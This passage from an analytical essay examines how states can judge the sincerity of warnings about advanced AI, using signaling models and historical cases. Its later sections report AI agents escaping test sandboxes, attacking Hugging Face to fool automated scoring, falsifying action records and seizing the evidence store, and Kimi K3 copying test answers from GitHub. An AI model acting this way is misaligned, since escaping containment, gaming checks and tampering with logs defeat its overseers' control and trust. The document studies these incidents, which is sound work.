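G ≤ δV / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.8 the right-hand side is 4V, so the sender tells the truth unless the lie is worth more than four years of being believed. With δ = 0.5 the threshold falls to one year. Sartori's reasoning applies to ordinary disputes, where G is moderate and the future is long, and Sobel's applies to exceptional ones. A warning about advanced AI looks more like an exception. A government that sees AI as a race to win, as President Trump does, would place a very high value on a rival's restraint now and perhaps a low value on its own credibility after the race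 is over.

Concern for reputation can also distort what honest senders say. Morris (1997) gives the example of an investment adviser who cares only about her clients but avoids recommending profitable trades that would make her look as if she were trying to unload stock. In his model, the biased adviser always wants the decision maker to lean one way and announces evidence for that side more often than the honest adviser does. Any such announcement therefore lowers the speaker's reputation, even if it turns out to be true. An honest adviser will accept that loss if the decision is important enough. When the decision is unimportant, the decision maker learns nothing from either adviser.

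By this logic, an honest AI agency might say nothing about a moderate danger to preserve its credibility for a graver one, so its silence would be less reassuring than the table implies. Honest and opportunistic senders both speak about the gravest dangers, the former because so much is at stake and the latter because they have a lot to gain. The receiver therefore keeps the value of q it already had.

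### Leaders who can lose their followers

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment at Florida State University on how people treat an adviser whose credibility is at risk. Each group had five investors and one adviser. Each investor could keep 7 units or invest them for a return equal to the number of people investing plus the quality of the project, which ran from 0 to 5. The investors could not see the quality. The adviser saw an estimate of it that was right 80% of the time and sent a recommendation, "Invest" or "Don't Invest". Advisers earned 10 units if all five invested and 2 if anyone did not, except at quality 0, where they earned 10 only if nobody invested. At quality 1 an adviser therefore earned more if everyone invested, even though the investors were bound to lose money.

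The groups played ten rounds without advice and twenty with it, and the investors learned the true quality after each round. Of the 84 advisers in the main versions of the experiment, only 12 consistently followed the self-serving rule of recommending investment at every estimate above 0. Another 44 were consistently more cautious, and the rest fitted no rule. In groups that had begun with almost no investment, advisers who held back at estimates of 0 and 1 were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median, but those who also held back at higher estimates did no better than the self-serving ones.

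Investors punished bad advice mildly and briefly. After an adviser recommended a project of quality 0 or 1, that adviser's next two recommendations to invest each drew an estimated 0.7 fewer investors. By the third, the effect had nearly halved and was no longer statistically significant. This penalty was milder than the one in the table's model, where a single false alarm removes most of a warning's force.

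The advisers then moved to new groups of people they had never misled, who saw a summary of the advisers' past rounds. Advisers with no bad recommendation on their record drew an average of 4.08 investors when they recommended investing, compared with 3.83 for those with one and 2.92 for those with two or more.

In one variation, investors could see afterwards what estimate the adviser had received, so they could tell a lie from an honest mistake. This made no significant difference to what anyone earned, though raising the accuracy of the estimate from 80% to 90% did. In another variation, investors saw the same estimate as the adviser from the start, so the advice told them nothing new, but about as many followed it as before (4.00 against 4.01). They were using it to guess what the other investors would do. Part of what an adviser loses after bad advice is therefore the power to coordinate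 people, which is separate from a reputation for honesty. Warnings about AI can also coordinate states, since a state may hold back only if it expects others to.

### False alarms outside the laboratory

Weather services have the longest public record of false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. It used casualties from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other influences on the toll. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The natural explanation is that people who have experienced false alarms take shelter less often, though the study measured deaths and injuries, not beliefs.

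In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate had no significant effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and participants' compliance with the advice.

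Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on whether people act on later warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. The actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person would take protective action, and respondents generally thought the warnings more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied coastal residents whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in the same summer, the first of which largely spared them. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second.

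People who misjudge the false-alarm rate cannot adjust to it, which may explain some of the null results. Because a foreign ministry keeps records, it will probably behave more like the participants who saw the outcome every night. But its officials may still remember one humiliating error better than many successes that drew little attention.

Responses to air-raid alerts in Ukraine faded in a different way. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), used location data from millions of smartphones to see whether people moved after an alert. Early in the war people moved quickly, and the researchers estimated that this prevented 35% to 45% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. The response weakened over the following months. They calculated that 8% to 15% of later casualties could have been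 avoided if it had stayed as strong as it was early in the war.

This decline does not show that q fell, since few Ukrainians can have doubted that the missiles were real or that their government wanted them to live. But each trip to a shelter takes sleep or working time, and the hundredth is harder to bear than the first. This raised C in the threshold C / (C + L), while belief may have stayed the same. A state that stops reacting to repeated AI warnings may likewise believe them as much as ever but be tired of taking precautions.

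### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

The United States has issued both true and false warnings in this century. Its warning about Iraqi weapons was false. In February 2003 Colin Powell presented the UN Security Council with intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and drawings of mobile biological weapons laboratories. France, Germany, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue. They had support from the inspectors, who had found no stockpiles, and in March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium were not authentic.

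Once the warning had proved false, a receiver that started at q = 0.5 should have lowered q to about 0.1 for warnings of this kind. Signs that officials had chosen their evidence selectively might have justified a lower value, but not zero. Honest agencies also make mistakes, and several governments that opposed the war had suspected Iraq of hiding something.

The second warning began in the autumn of 2021, when American officials told allies that Russia was preparing a large attack on Ukraine. In December they described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and over the next weeks the American and British governments made public a series of alleged Russian plots. Many doubted the warnings. President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. The French chief of the defense staff, Thierry Burkhard, later said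 that French intelligence had thought a conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. Many also remembered Iraq, as Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, acknowledged before the Security Council on 17 February 2022, adding that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". Russia invaded a week later.

The French error seems to have come more from the prior than from q. Burkhard's explanation was about what a sensible Russian government would do. A receiver that gives an invasion a 2% chance will still doubt it after a fairly strong warning.

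What should the invasion have done to q? By the table, nothing, because an opportunist that wanted to rally NATO would have warned too. But the table knows only "warning" and "silence", and Washington had said much more than that there was a danger. It had predicted a full-scale attack, from several directions and with Kyiv as a target. Suppose that a sender which reports its findings gets such particulars right half the time, and one which makes them up gets them right one time in twenty. The odds of honesty then rise tenfold, and a receiver at 0.1 moves to about 0.53. (These figures are invented, and the true ratio could easily be half or double.)

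The gain in credibility applies mostly to warnings about Russian forces. An opportunistic government with excellent spies would also have got the details right, so some of the credit belongs to the agencies' competence rather than the government's honesty. Skill at reading troop movements is weak evidence of skill at judging whether an AI system will escape control. American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, which should have tempered any new respect for their military forecasts.

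A less famous episode may be better evidence of honesty. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them. American officials voiced concern but did not announce that a full invasion was coming, though an opportunist would have had much the same reasons to announce one then as in the following winter. This was close to the correct silence in the last row of the table.

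### Warnings that never come due

It was clear within months whether each of those warnings was right. A warning that advanced AI may escape human control can remain unresolved for decades, in which case the sender's track record is never complete.

An open warning still affects q. If a receiver puts the danger at 10%, it expects an honest sender to warn with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and an opportunist with probability 0.9. Hearing the warning therefore lowers q from 0.5 to about 0.17, while raising the probability of danger from 10% to 17%. A receiver that initially puts the danger at 50% lowers q only to 0.36. Two governments can thus reason correctly from the same warning and still reach very different opinions of the sender.

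Repeating a warning adds very little evidence. If there is no danger, the first warning was a false alarm, and its sender is nine times as likely to be an opportunist, who would repeat it regardless, as to be honest. A second warning about the same danger therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, even if an honest sender would have investigated afresh before repeating itself, and raises the skeptic's probability of danger from 17% to 18%.

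Warnings about averted disasters are even harder to judge. If the receiver heeds a warning and nothing happens, the outcome alone doesn't show whether restraint removed the danger or the danger never existed. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that could not handle the new date, and few systems failed. Some people credit the repairs, but others point out that Italy and some other countries prepared much less and also had few failures. Blinken anticipated this problem when he told the Security Council that his government would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade. A receiver that counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm will punish senders whose warnings worked. The comparison with Italy suggests looking at what happened to those who ignored the warning.

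In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fluent paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

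GPT-2 did little visible harm once anyone could download it, which supports calling the warning a false alarm. There is little reason to think the staged release averted a disaster, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own version of the full model in August. But OpenAI had not forecast a catastrophe. It had called the staged release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, while journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. A fair scorer would judge the company on its own words, which raised a possibility about machine-written text that better models later made much more pressing. Whether the warning counts as unresolved or as a false alarm hardly matters for a skeptic, whose q falls to 0.17 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. It matters more for a receiver with a prior of 50%, for whom the values are 0.36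 and 0.1.

Senders can make their records easier to score by attaching dates and probabilities to their warnings. Amodei's warning in September 2026 gave a timeframe of six to twelve months, but it concerned what a swarm of AI agents might be able to do, so he will not have been wrong if no swarm takes over the internet by September 2027. If he had put the chance of a takeover at 20%, that single outcome would still prove little, but a skeptical state could check whether about four of twenty such forecasts came true.

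### Whose record counts

To use a track record, the receiver has to know whose record to check. Guisinger and Smith compared what happens when a reputation for honesty belongs to the country with what happens when it belongs to the leader. When it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove one caught bluffing, because a successor starts with a clean record. They concluded that diplomacy works better where leaders answer to their public. If reputations belong to leaders, the Iraq warning counts toward the record of George W. Bush's administration and the Ukraine warning toward that of Joe Biden's, and neither is much evidence about Donald Trump's.

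Agencies outlast presidents, and their records differ even within one government. In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department's experts doubted that Iraq had bought its aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. A foreign government that had kept a separate q for each agency would have learned more from the episode than one that lowered a single q for the whole American government.

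People who move between companies take part of the record with them. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI in 2019 and a co-author of the paper that introduced GPT-2, and two years later he helped found Anthropic. A receiver that counts GPT-2 against OpenAI's present warnings should also count some of it against Amodei's, and should count it less against OpenAI's because the company's leading researchers have largely changed. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, new groups did go by the person's record, but they were given a table of it.

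Beijing may treat American companies and the American government as a single sender. If it does, one firm's false alarm lowers q for all of them. Each firm then bears only part of the damage from its own exaggerations, so it has less reason to avoid them.

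## Evidence the receiver can check

A receiver relies on track records because it cannot examine the grounds for a warning. If the sender provides *verifiable evidence*, meaning evidence the receiver can test without trusting the sender, the sender's honesty matters less. It still matters somewhat because the sender usually decides what to provide, and most of the theory concerns that decision.

### Reading silence as the worst case

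Suppose a government's tests of its own AI systems produce a danger score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The government wants the receiver to believe the score is as high as possible. It can show the score or say nothing, but it cannot forge one.

If every sender kept quiet, the receiver would assume the average score, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 would show its score. Only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent. Their average is 2, so a sender with a 3 would show its score too. That would lower the average among silent senders to 1.5, and a sender with a 2 would also show its score. Only senders with a 1 would still be silent, so a receiver that heard nothing would know the score was 1. Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper of the same year, showed that a skeptical receiver can get senders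 to reveal their evidence in this way.

When evidence is missing, a skeptic assumes whatever is worst for the sender, which depends on what the sender wants. A state that wants to alarm its rivals would show proof of danger if it had any, so a skeptic takes missing proof to mean there is little danger. A company that wants to sell the same system would rather show a good safety result, so a skeptic takes its silence about a safety test to mean the system did badly.

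The receiver therefore has to understand the sender's interests. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated receiver that knows those interests and the relevant variables may not need competing sources. If the receiver lacks this knowledge, competition between interested parties is not generally enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize another of the paper's results, the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some sender wants it known. American AI politics partly meets this condition, because Amodei would want people to know if the danger were real, and President Trump would want them to know if it were not. But the result assumes that each side holds the evidence, and the companies hold most of it.

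### When the receiver cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unraveling fails if a silent sender might have nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) seeks to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In the model, a manager may or may not have the information, and one who doesn't have it cannot prove that.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the government in the example has tested its systems. An untested system has an expected score of 3. If governments that had tested hid only scores of 1, the average score among all silent governments, tested or not, would be 2.67, so a government with a 2 would do better to stay silent too. That lowers the average to 2.57, but a government with a 3 still does better to reveal its score. In equilibrium, then, governments hide scores of 1 and 2, and a receiver that hears nothing should expect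 a score of 2.57. If the chance of testing is 90%, governments hide only scores of 1, and the receiver should expect 1.71 from a silent government.

A rule requiring laboratories to run a particular test by a particular date would help the receiver even if it didn't require them to publish the result. As long as outsiders could see that a laboratory had run the test, its silence about the result would be informative.

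Governments also tend to choose among a few policies, whereas the receiver in the basic model can adjust its response to any score. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines how senders can keep some information back when the receiver has only a few options. Suppose the receiver will sign an agreement only if it expects a score of at least 4. A sender with a 3 can prove that its score is "3 or more" without giving the number. If senders with a 4 or a 5 make the same claim, the average is 4 and the receiver signs. The senders with higher scores have no reason to be more exact, because they already get the agreement. A receiver can prevent this by treating any vague claim as the lowest score consistent with it.

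Real people are less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the game in a laboratory. Each sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would guess, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting.

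A foreign ministry almost never learns what unpublished test results showed, so it may not be suspicious enough when a company that is trying to reassure it withholds some. It could make the opposite mistake with a rival's warning and conclude from missing proof that none exists, when the rival may have other reasons to withhold it.

### One positive result out of twenty

A sender that shows its evidence can still choose which evidence to show. Suppose a test for a dangerous tendency comes out positive 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of danger from 10% to 53%.

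Now suppose the sender ran twenty such tests, independent of one another, and publicizes one positive. The receiver should ask how probable it was that the sender would have a positive to publicize. If the danger is real, at least one is practically certain. If there is no danger, the probability is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

which makes the likelihood ratio about 1.6.

| Tests run, one positive shown | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
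|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 53% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 11% |

The receiver usually doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. If it thinks one and twenty are equally likely, the ratio is 2.2. That is much closer to the 1.6 for twenty tests than to the 10 for one, because senders that run twenty tests produce nearly all the false positives.

These figures assume that the sender would show a single positive however many it had, as a company might when it wants one vivid demonstration for the press. If the receiver knows that the sender ran twenty tests and would gladly have shown every positive, one positive means nineteen negatives. A real danger should have produced about ten positives. Exactly one is some 20,000 times more probable without the danger than with it, so the same published result would be overwhelming evidence that the danger is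 absent. (Tests of a single AI system are seldom independent, which would make the real number much less extreme.)

A sender can also select evidence before it has any results. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders that start out knowing no more than the receiver and then gather information in private. Such a sender can search hard where it expects to find danger and not look elsewhere.

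### A truthful test that favors the sender

A sender that designs the test keeps an advantage even if it publishes everything. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to carry out to persuade a judge. Their numbers also fit a warning. The receiver puts the probability of danger at 30% and will hold back if it reaches 50%, so without further evidence it carries on.

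The sender announces a test that is always positive if the danger is real and is positive in three sevenths of cases (43%) if it is not. It runs the test once and reports the result truthfully. The probability of a positive is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the receiver's posterior after a positive is 0.3 / 0.6, or exactly 50%. It holds back. The sender thus gets restraint 60% of the time, though the danger is real only 30% of the time, and it has deceived nobody.

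The receiver reasons correctly but gains nothing from the test. Without the test, it would always carry on and be wrong in the 30% of cases where the danger is real. With the test, it is wrong just as often, but all its errors are false alarms.

Bayes' rule limits what the sender can achieve, because the receiver's posteriors must average to its prior. A test can therefore bring the receiver to its threshold with a probability of at most prior ÷ threshold. A skeptic that starts at 10% and holds back only at 50% or higher will do so at most 20% of the time, however the test is designed.

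The receiver does better if it picks the test. Suppose it picks the earlier test, which detects half of all real dangers and gives false alarms in 5% of safe cases. A positive result then raises the probability of danger from 30% to 81%. The receiver misses a real danger in 15% of cases and holds back needlessly in 3.5%, so it is wrong 18.5% of the time, down from 30%. This test is more useful to the receiver than the sender's, even though the sender's never missed a real danger, because a positive result is stronger evidence of danger.

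When the receiver cannot choose the tests, the sender can register them in advance, stating how many it will run, what counts as a positive and when it will publish all the results. The sender then can't run twenty tests and pick one afterwards. But it can still register a test with a 43% false-alarm rate, so the receiver also needs to measure that rate itself, for instance by trying the test on systems that both sides agree are harmless.

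A receiver that does not want to be convinced can abuse its power to choose the tests by picking ones that almost never come out positive, even if the danger is real. Negative results from such tests carry almost no information, so the receiver should not be reassured by them.

### Proof that exposes its source or spreads the danger

A sender may have good evidence and still have a sound reason not to show it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the *disclosure dilemma*. In their work on nuclear intelligence, a state that catches another breaking the rules often keeps quiet because the proof would reveal the informant or wiretap that produced it. American officials faced the same dilemma when they warned of the invasion of Ukraine.

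*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that such a cost stops unraveling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. A smaller cost does not excuse silence. In the example with scores from 1 to 5, suppose every sender has tested its systems. If showing a score costs the sender the equivalent of 0.4 points, all senders above 1 still show theirs. If it costs 2 points, only a sender with a 5 does.

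When disclosure is equally burdensome for every sender, those with weaker evidence stay silent and those with the strongest evidence disclose it. Warnings about AI can reverse this pattern. If a state says its system can find ways into the software that hospitals depend on, complete proof would include the weaknesses it found, and publishing them would help attackers. The more dangerous the capability, the more harm it would do to prove it. A silent state may then have found something trivial or something very dangerous, and a skeptic that takes silence as a sign of weak evidence will overlook the states with dangerous findings.

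Secrecy becomes a weaker excuse once others can reproduce the capability. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with more elaborate supporting software to match the results of Anthropic's Mythos model in finding software vulnerabilities. Outsiders had therefore checked a claim about a dangerous ability without access to the original system. The match also suggested that the ability was already spreading, so secrecy would have protected less than Anthropic might have hoped.

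A sender can sometimes prove a result without revealing the method. The receiver could give the sender a sealed copy of its own software and ask for a private report of the flaws it finds. A good report would show that the sender can find such flaws, but a team of human specialists might have produced the same list. To test whether an AI system did the work, the receiver would have to set more targets and a shorter deadline than people could manage.

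### How much trust each kind of evidence needs

Evidence about AI can be ranked by how much the receiver still has to take on trust.

| Evidence | What the receiver still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The sender's honesty, its competence and its choice of what to mention |
| Published report | That the records behind the report are genuine and complete |
| Outside investigation | The investigators, and the access the sender gave them |
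| Repeatable test | The design of the test, and that everyone is testing the same system |
| Behavior in the receiver's own models | Its own engineers |

The ranking concerns trust only. A careful outside investigation of a serious incident can be more informative than a repeatable test of something trivial.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents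 were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

The public therefore knew of the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was the cause. Whatever its motives, the company did not choose this episode from its test results to support a warning. Some selection remains, because laboratories run many tests and the public hears about the few that go badly wrong.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini noted that it omitted the agents' exact instructions and contained no code. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, was slightly shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. A skeptic would learn more from the victim's account, because Hugging Face had its own records and did not need to rely on OpenAI's.

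On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation it had carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

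The investigation is also an example of how to check for selected evidence. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and they revised their account substantially. They then drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity.

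METR also had to accept other limits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions and could redact any non-public information, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so METR could not rule out tampering, though it thought this unlikely. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it, so a receiver that trusts METR has no extra reason to trust that report.

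The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled them. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Hugging Face had analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Chinese analysts would therefore have had a suitable tool for checking the story themselves, but they would have needed the transcripts.

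METR also could not rerun the events, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a full investigation requires, including the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations.

Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to a repeatable test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model in the institute's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Another laboratory with the same tests could check whether it gets a similar rate, which nobody can do with a single incident. A Chinese laboratory would still need access to the American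 models, which their makers do not offer in China.

### Who tested Kimi K3

In a milder episode in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. News reports disagreed about who had tested it. The Straits Times, in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), described the setting as a British government sandbox, a sealed test environment. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, placed the tests in the United Kingdom.

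The tester was in fact Frontier Security, an American startup. Ticong (2026) explains in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier built its environment with Inspect, free software that the British institute publishes. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software. It had examined Kimi K3 separately, which may have added to the confusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute's joint evaluation with its American counterpart, found the model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading systems.

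The mistake affects how much weight the report deserves. Frontier is a young security company that benefits from attention to security problems, whereas a British agency would have had nothing to sell.

The two sides agree on most of what happened. Frontier expected the model to work without outside access, but the model found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub and took the test answers from there, without attacking anyone. Frontier's chief executive saw this as evidence that the model lacked internal restraints, while the institute blamed Frontier's setup. Both may be right, since the environment had a gap and the model used it. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), which covered the dispute in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026).

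The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) points out that anyone can download Kimi K3. A Chinese state laboratory could therefore run the model a thousand times in an environment with a deliberate gap and count how often it cheats, without having to trust Frontier, the British institute or any American company. Of the evidence available to a skeptical state, this requires the least trust, though so far it concerns only cheating on a test.

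A state can learn less from its own models if they are well behind the leading ones. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the type of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If a dangerous tendency appears only in stronger systems, good behavior in weaker ones has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a state that insists on seeing the danger in its own models may have to build a dangerous system first.

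### India's measurements of methane

In the early 1990s India could check a claim about its own territory without any such risk. Flooded rice fields give off methane, a greenhouse gas, and American estimates ranked India's fields among the largest sources in the world. The estimates relied heavily on measurements from other countries. A high figure would have strengthened the case for asking India to cut its emissions, so India had reason to suspect it.

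Indian scientists measured methane in 1991 in fields across the main rice-growing regions. The American estimate is usually quoted as about 38 million tonnes a year, and the Indian one as about 4 million. Many Indian fields are flooded for only part of the season and contain less organic matter than the fields used for the American estimate, so they give off less methane. Later estimates by others came much closer to the Indian figure.

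India also had an interest in the answer, so another government would have been right to discount its result until others confirmed it. That interest did not matter for India's own decision, provided it had not misled itself. India also did not have to settle whether the Americans had exaggerated deliberately. They had probably just extrapolated from the wrong fields, and assessing their sincerity would not have revealed that error.

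The measurement was possible because the gas was already rising from fields that India controlled. It was also a direct measurement of the quantity in dispute. No such measurement exists for the claim that AI will escape human control.

### What present misbehavior leaves unproved

The July incident leaves little doubt that AI agents can attack an outside company without anyone asking them to. To cause a catastrophe, agents would also have to be willing to do far greater harm, able to do it against defenders who were looking for them, and able to continue after people tried to stop them.

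The evidence on these further steps is uneven. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task, and OpenAI took a week to notice, which is a bad sign for oversight. Yet the agents were trying to get a better score on a test. The attack wound down once many of their runs had ended, although OpenAI reported that other agents got into OpenAI's own systems in the following days. The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include whether agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances or whether the episode was part of a wider pattern.

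Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her knowledge of the transcripts gives that opinion some weight, but it is a forecast, and a receiver can accept every finding in the report and still reject her forecast.

How far the incident should raise a skeptic's estimate depends on how probable such an incident would be if AI will remain controllable. Suppose it was 95% probable if advanced AI will escape control. A skeptic who thinks new technology always has alarming accidents might put the probability at 60% even if AI will remain controllable. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises a prior of 10% to 15%. Someone who thinks controllable systems would hardly ever behave like this might put it at 20%. The ratio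 is then 4.75, which raises the same prior to 35%. These numbers are guesses, but two people can disagree this much while accepting every fact about July.

A skeptical state cannot reasonably demand direct proof, because only a catastrophe would conclusively show that one can happen. It can ask for evidence on the intermediate steps, such as whether agents resist being shut down, or whether cheating becomes rarer when developers train against it. It should write down beforehand how probable it thinks each result would be with and without the danger. Otherwise it can decide after every incident that it would have expected the same from a controllable technology, and never change its estimate.

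## Why self-imposed restrictions can show that a warning is sincere

A receiver that cannot check the evidence behind a warning can still watch what the sender does with its own technology. A government that thinks its most advanced AI might escape control has a reason to stop building it, while a government without that worry would give up something useful by stopping. A *self-binding restriction*, a limit the sender puts on its own development or use of the technology, can therefore reveal what the sender believes. How much it reveals depends on what an unworried sender would lose by imposing the same limit.

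### The separating condition

Let B be the sender's gain if the receiver believes the warning. For a state that leads in AI, B might be the value of having its rival slow down. By restraining itself, the sender loses k_D if it thinks the danger is real and k_N if it does not. Normally k_D is smaller, because a sender that expects a system to cause a disaster doesn't lose much by going without it.

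Suppose the receiver believes a warning that comes with restraint and ignores one that comes without. A worried sender will then restrain itself if B is at least k_D. An unworried sender will decline to imitate it if B is less than k_N. The signal separates the two when both conditions hold:

k_D ≤ B < k_N.

| Situation | k_D | k_N | B | Worried sender's net gain | Unworried sender's net gain | Who restrains itself |
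|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gain from being believed | 4 | 15 | 10 | +6 | −5 | Only the worried |
| Large gain | 4 | 15 | 20 | +16 | +5 | Both |
| Small gain | 4 | 15 | 3 | −1 | −12 | Neither |
| Moderate gain, but a large lead | 4 | 6 | 10 | +6 | +4 | Both |

When B = 10, the receiver can infer from restraint that the sender is worried. This inference fails when B = 20, because slowing the rival is then worth enough that an unworried sender would also accept a loss of 15 to do it.

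A large lead has the same effect. A laboratory two years ahead of its competitors can pause for six months and still finish first, so it loses little by pausing even if it sees no danger. With k_N at 6, an unworried sender gains 4 by pausing. The lead probably lowers k_D as well, but that doesn't make the pause more informative, because the worried sender was already willing to pause. A pause is therefore least informative when it comes from the state that can pause most easily.

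At B = 3 neither sender restrains itself, so the receiver learns nothing from the lack of restraint. If Washington expects Beijing to carry on regardless, B is close to zero, and even a badly frightened American government might carry on too. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that states with good intentions often hesitate to make cooperative gestures because the available ones leave them exposed, which amounts to a high k_D. A skeptic who says "if they meant it, they would stop" is assuming that a sincere sender would find stopping worthwhile.

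Yoder also points out that a credible signal has to be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one. Receivers can easily misjudge a signal by asking how much the sender has suffered. A company that shelves a model it considers dangerous may feel that it has lost nothing, but its decision is still good evidence of worry if a company without that fear would have sold the model for billions.

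In practice the receiver has to guess at B and k_N, so it can seldom be sure that an unworried sender would have refused. Let m be the probability that an unworried sender would impose the same restriction. Suppose, as in the honest-or-opportunist model, that the sender's methods find a danger 90% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there is not, and that every sender that finds a danger restrains itself. The likelihood ratio of restraint is then

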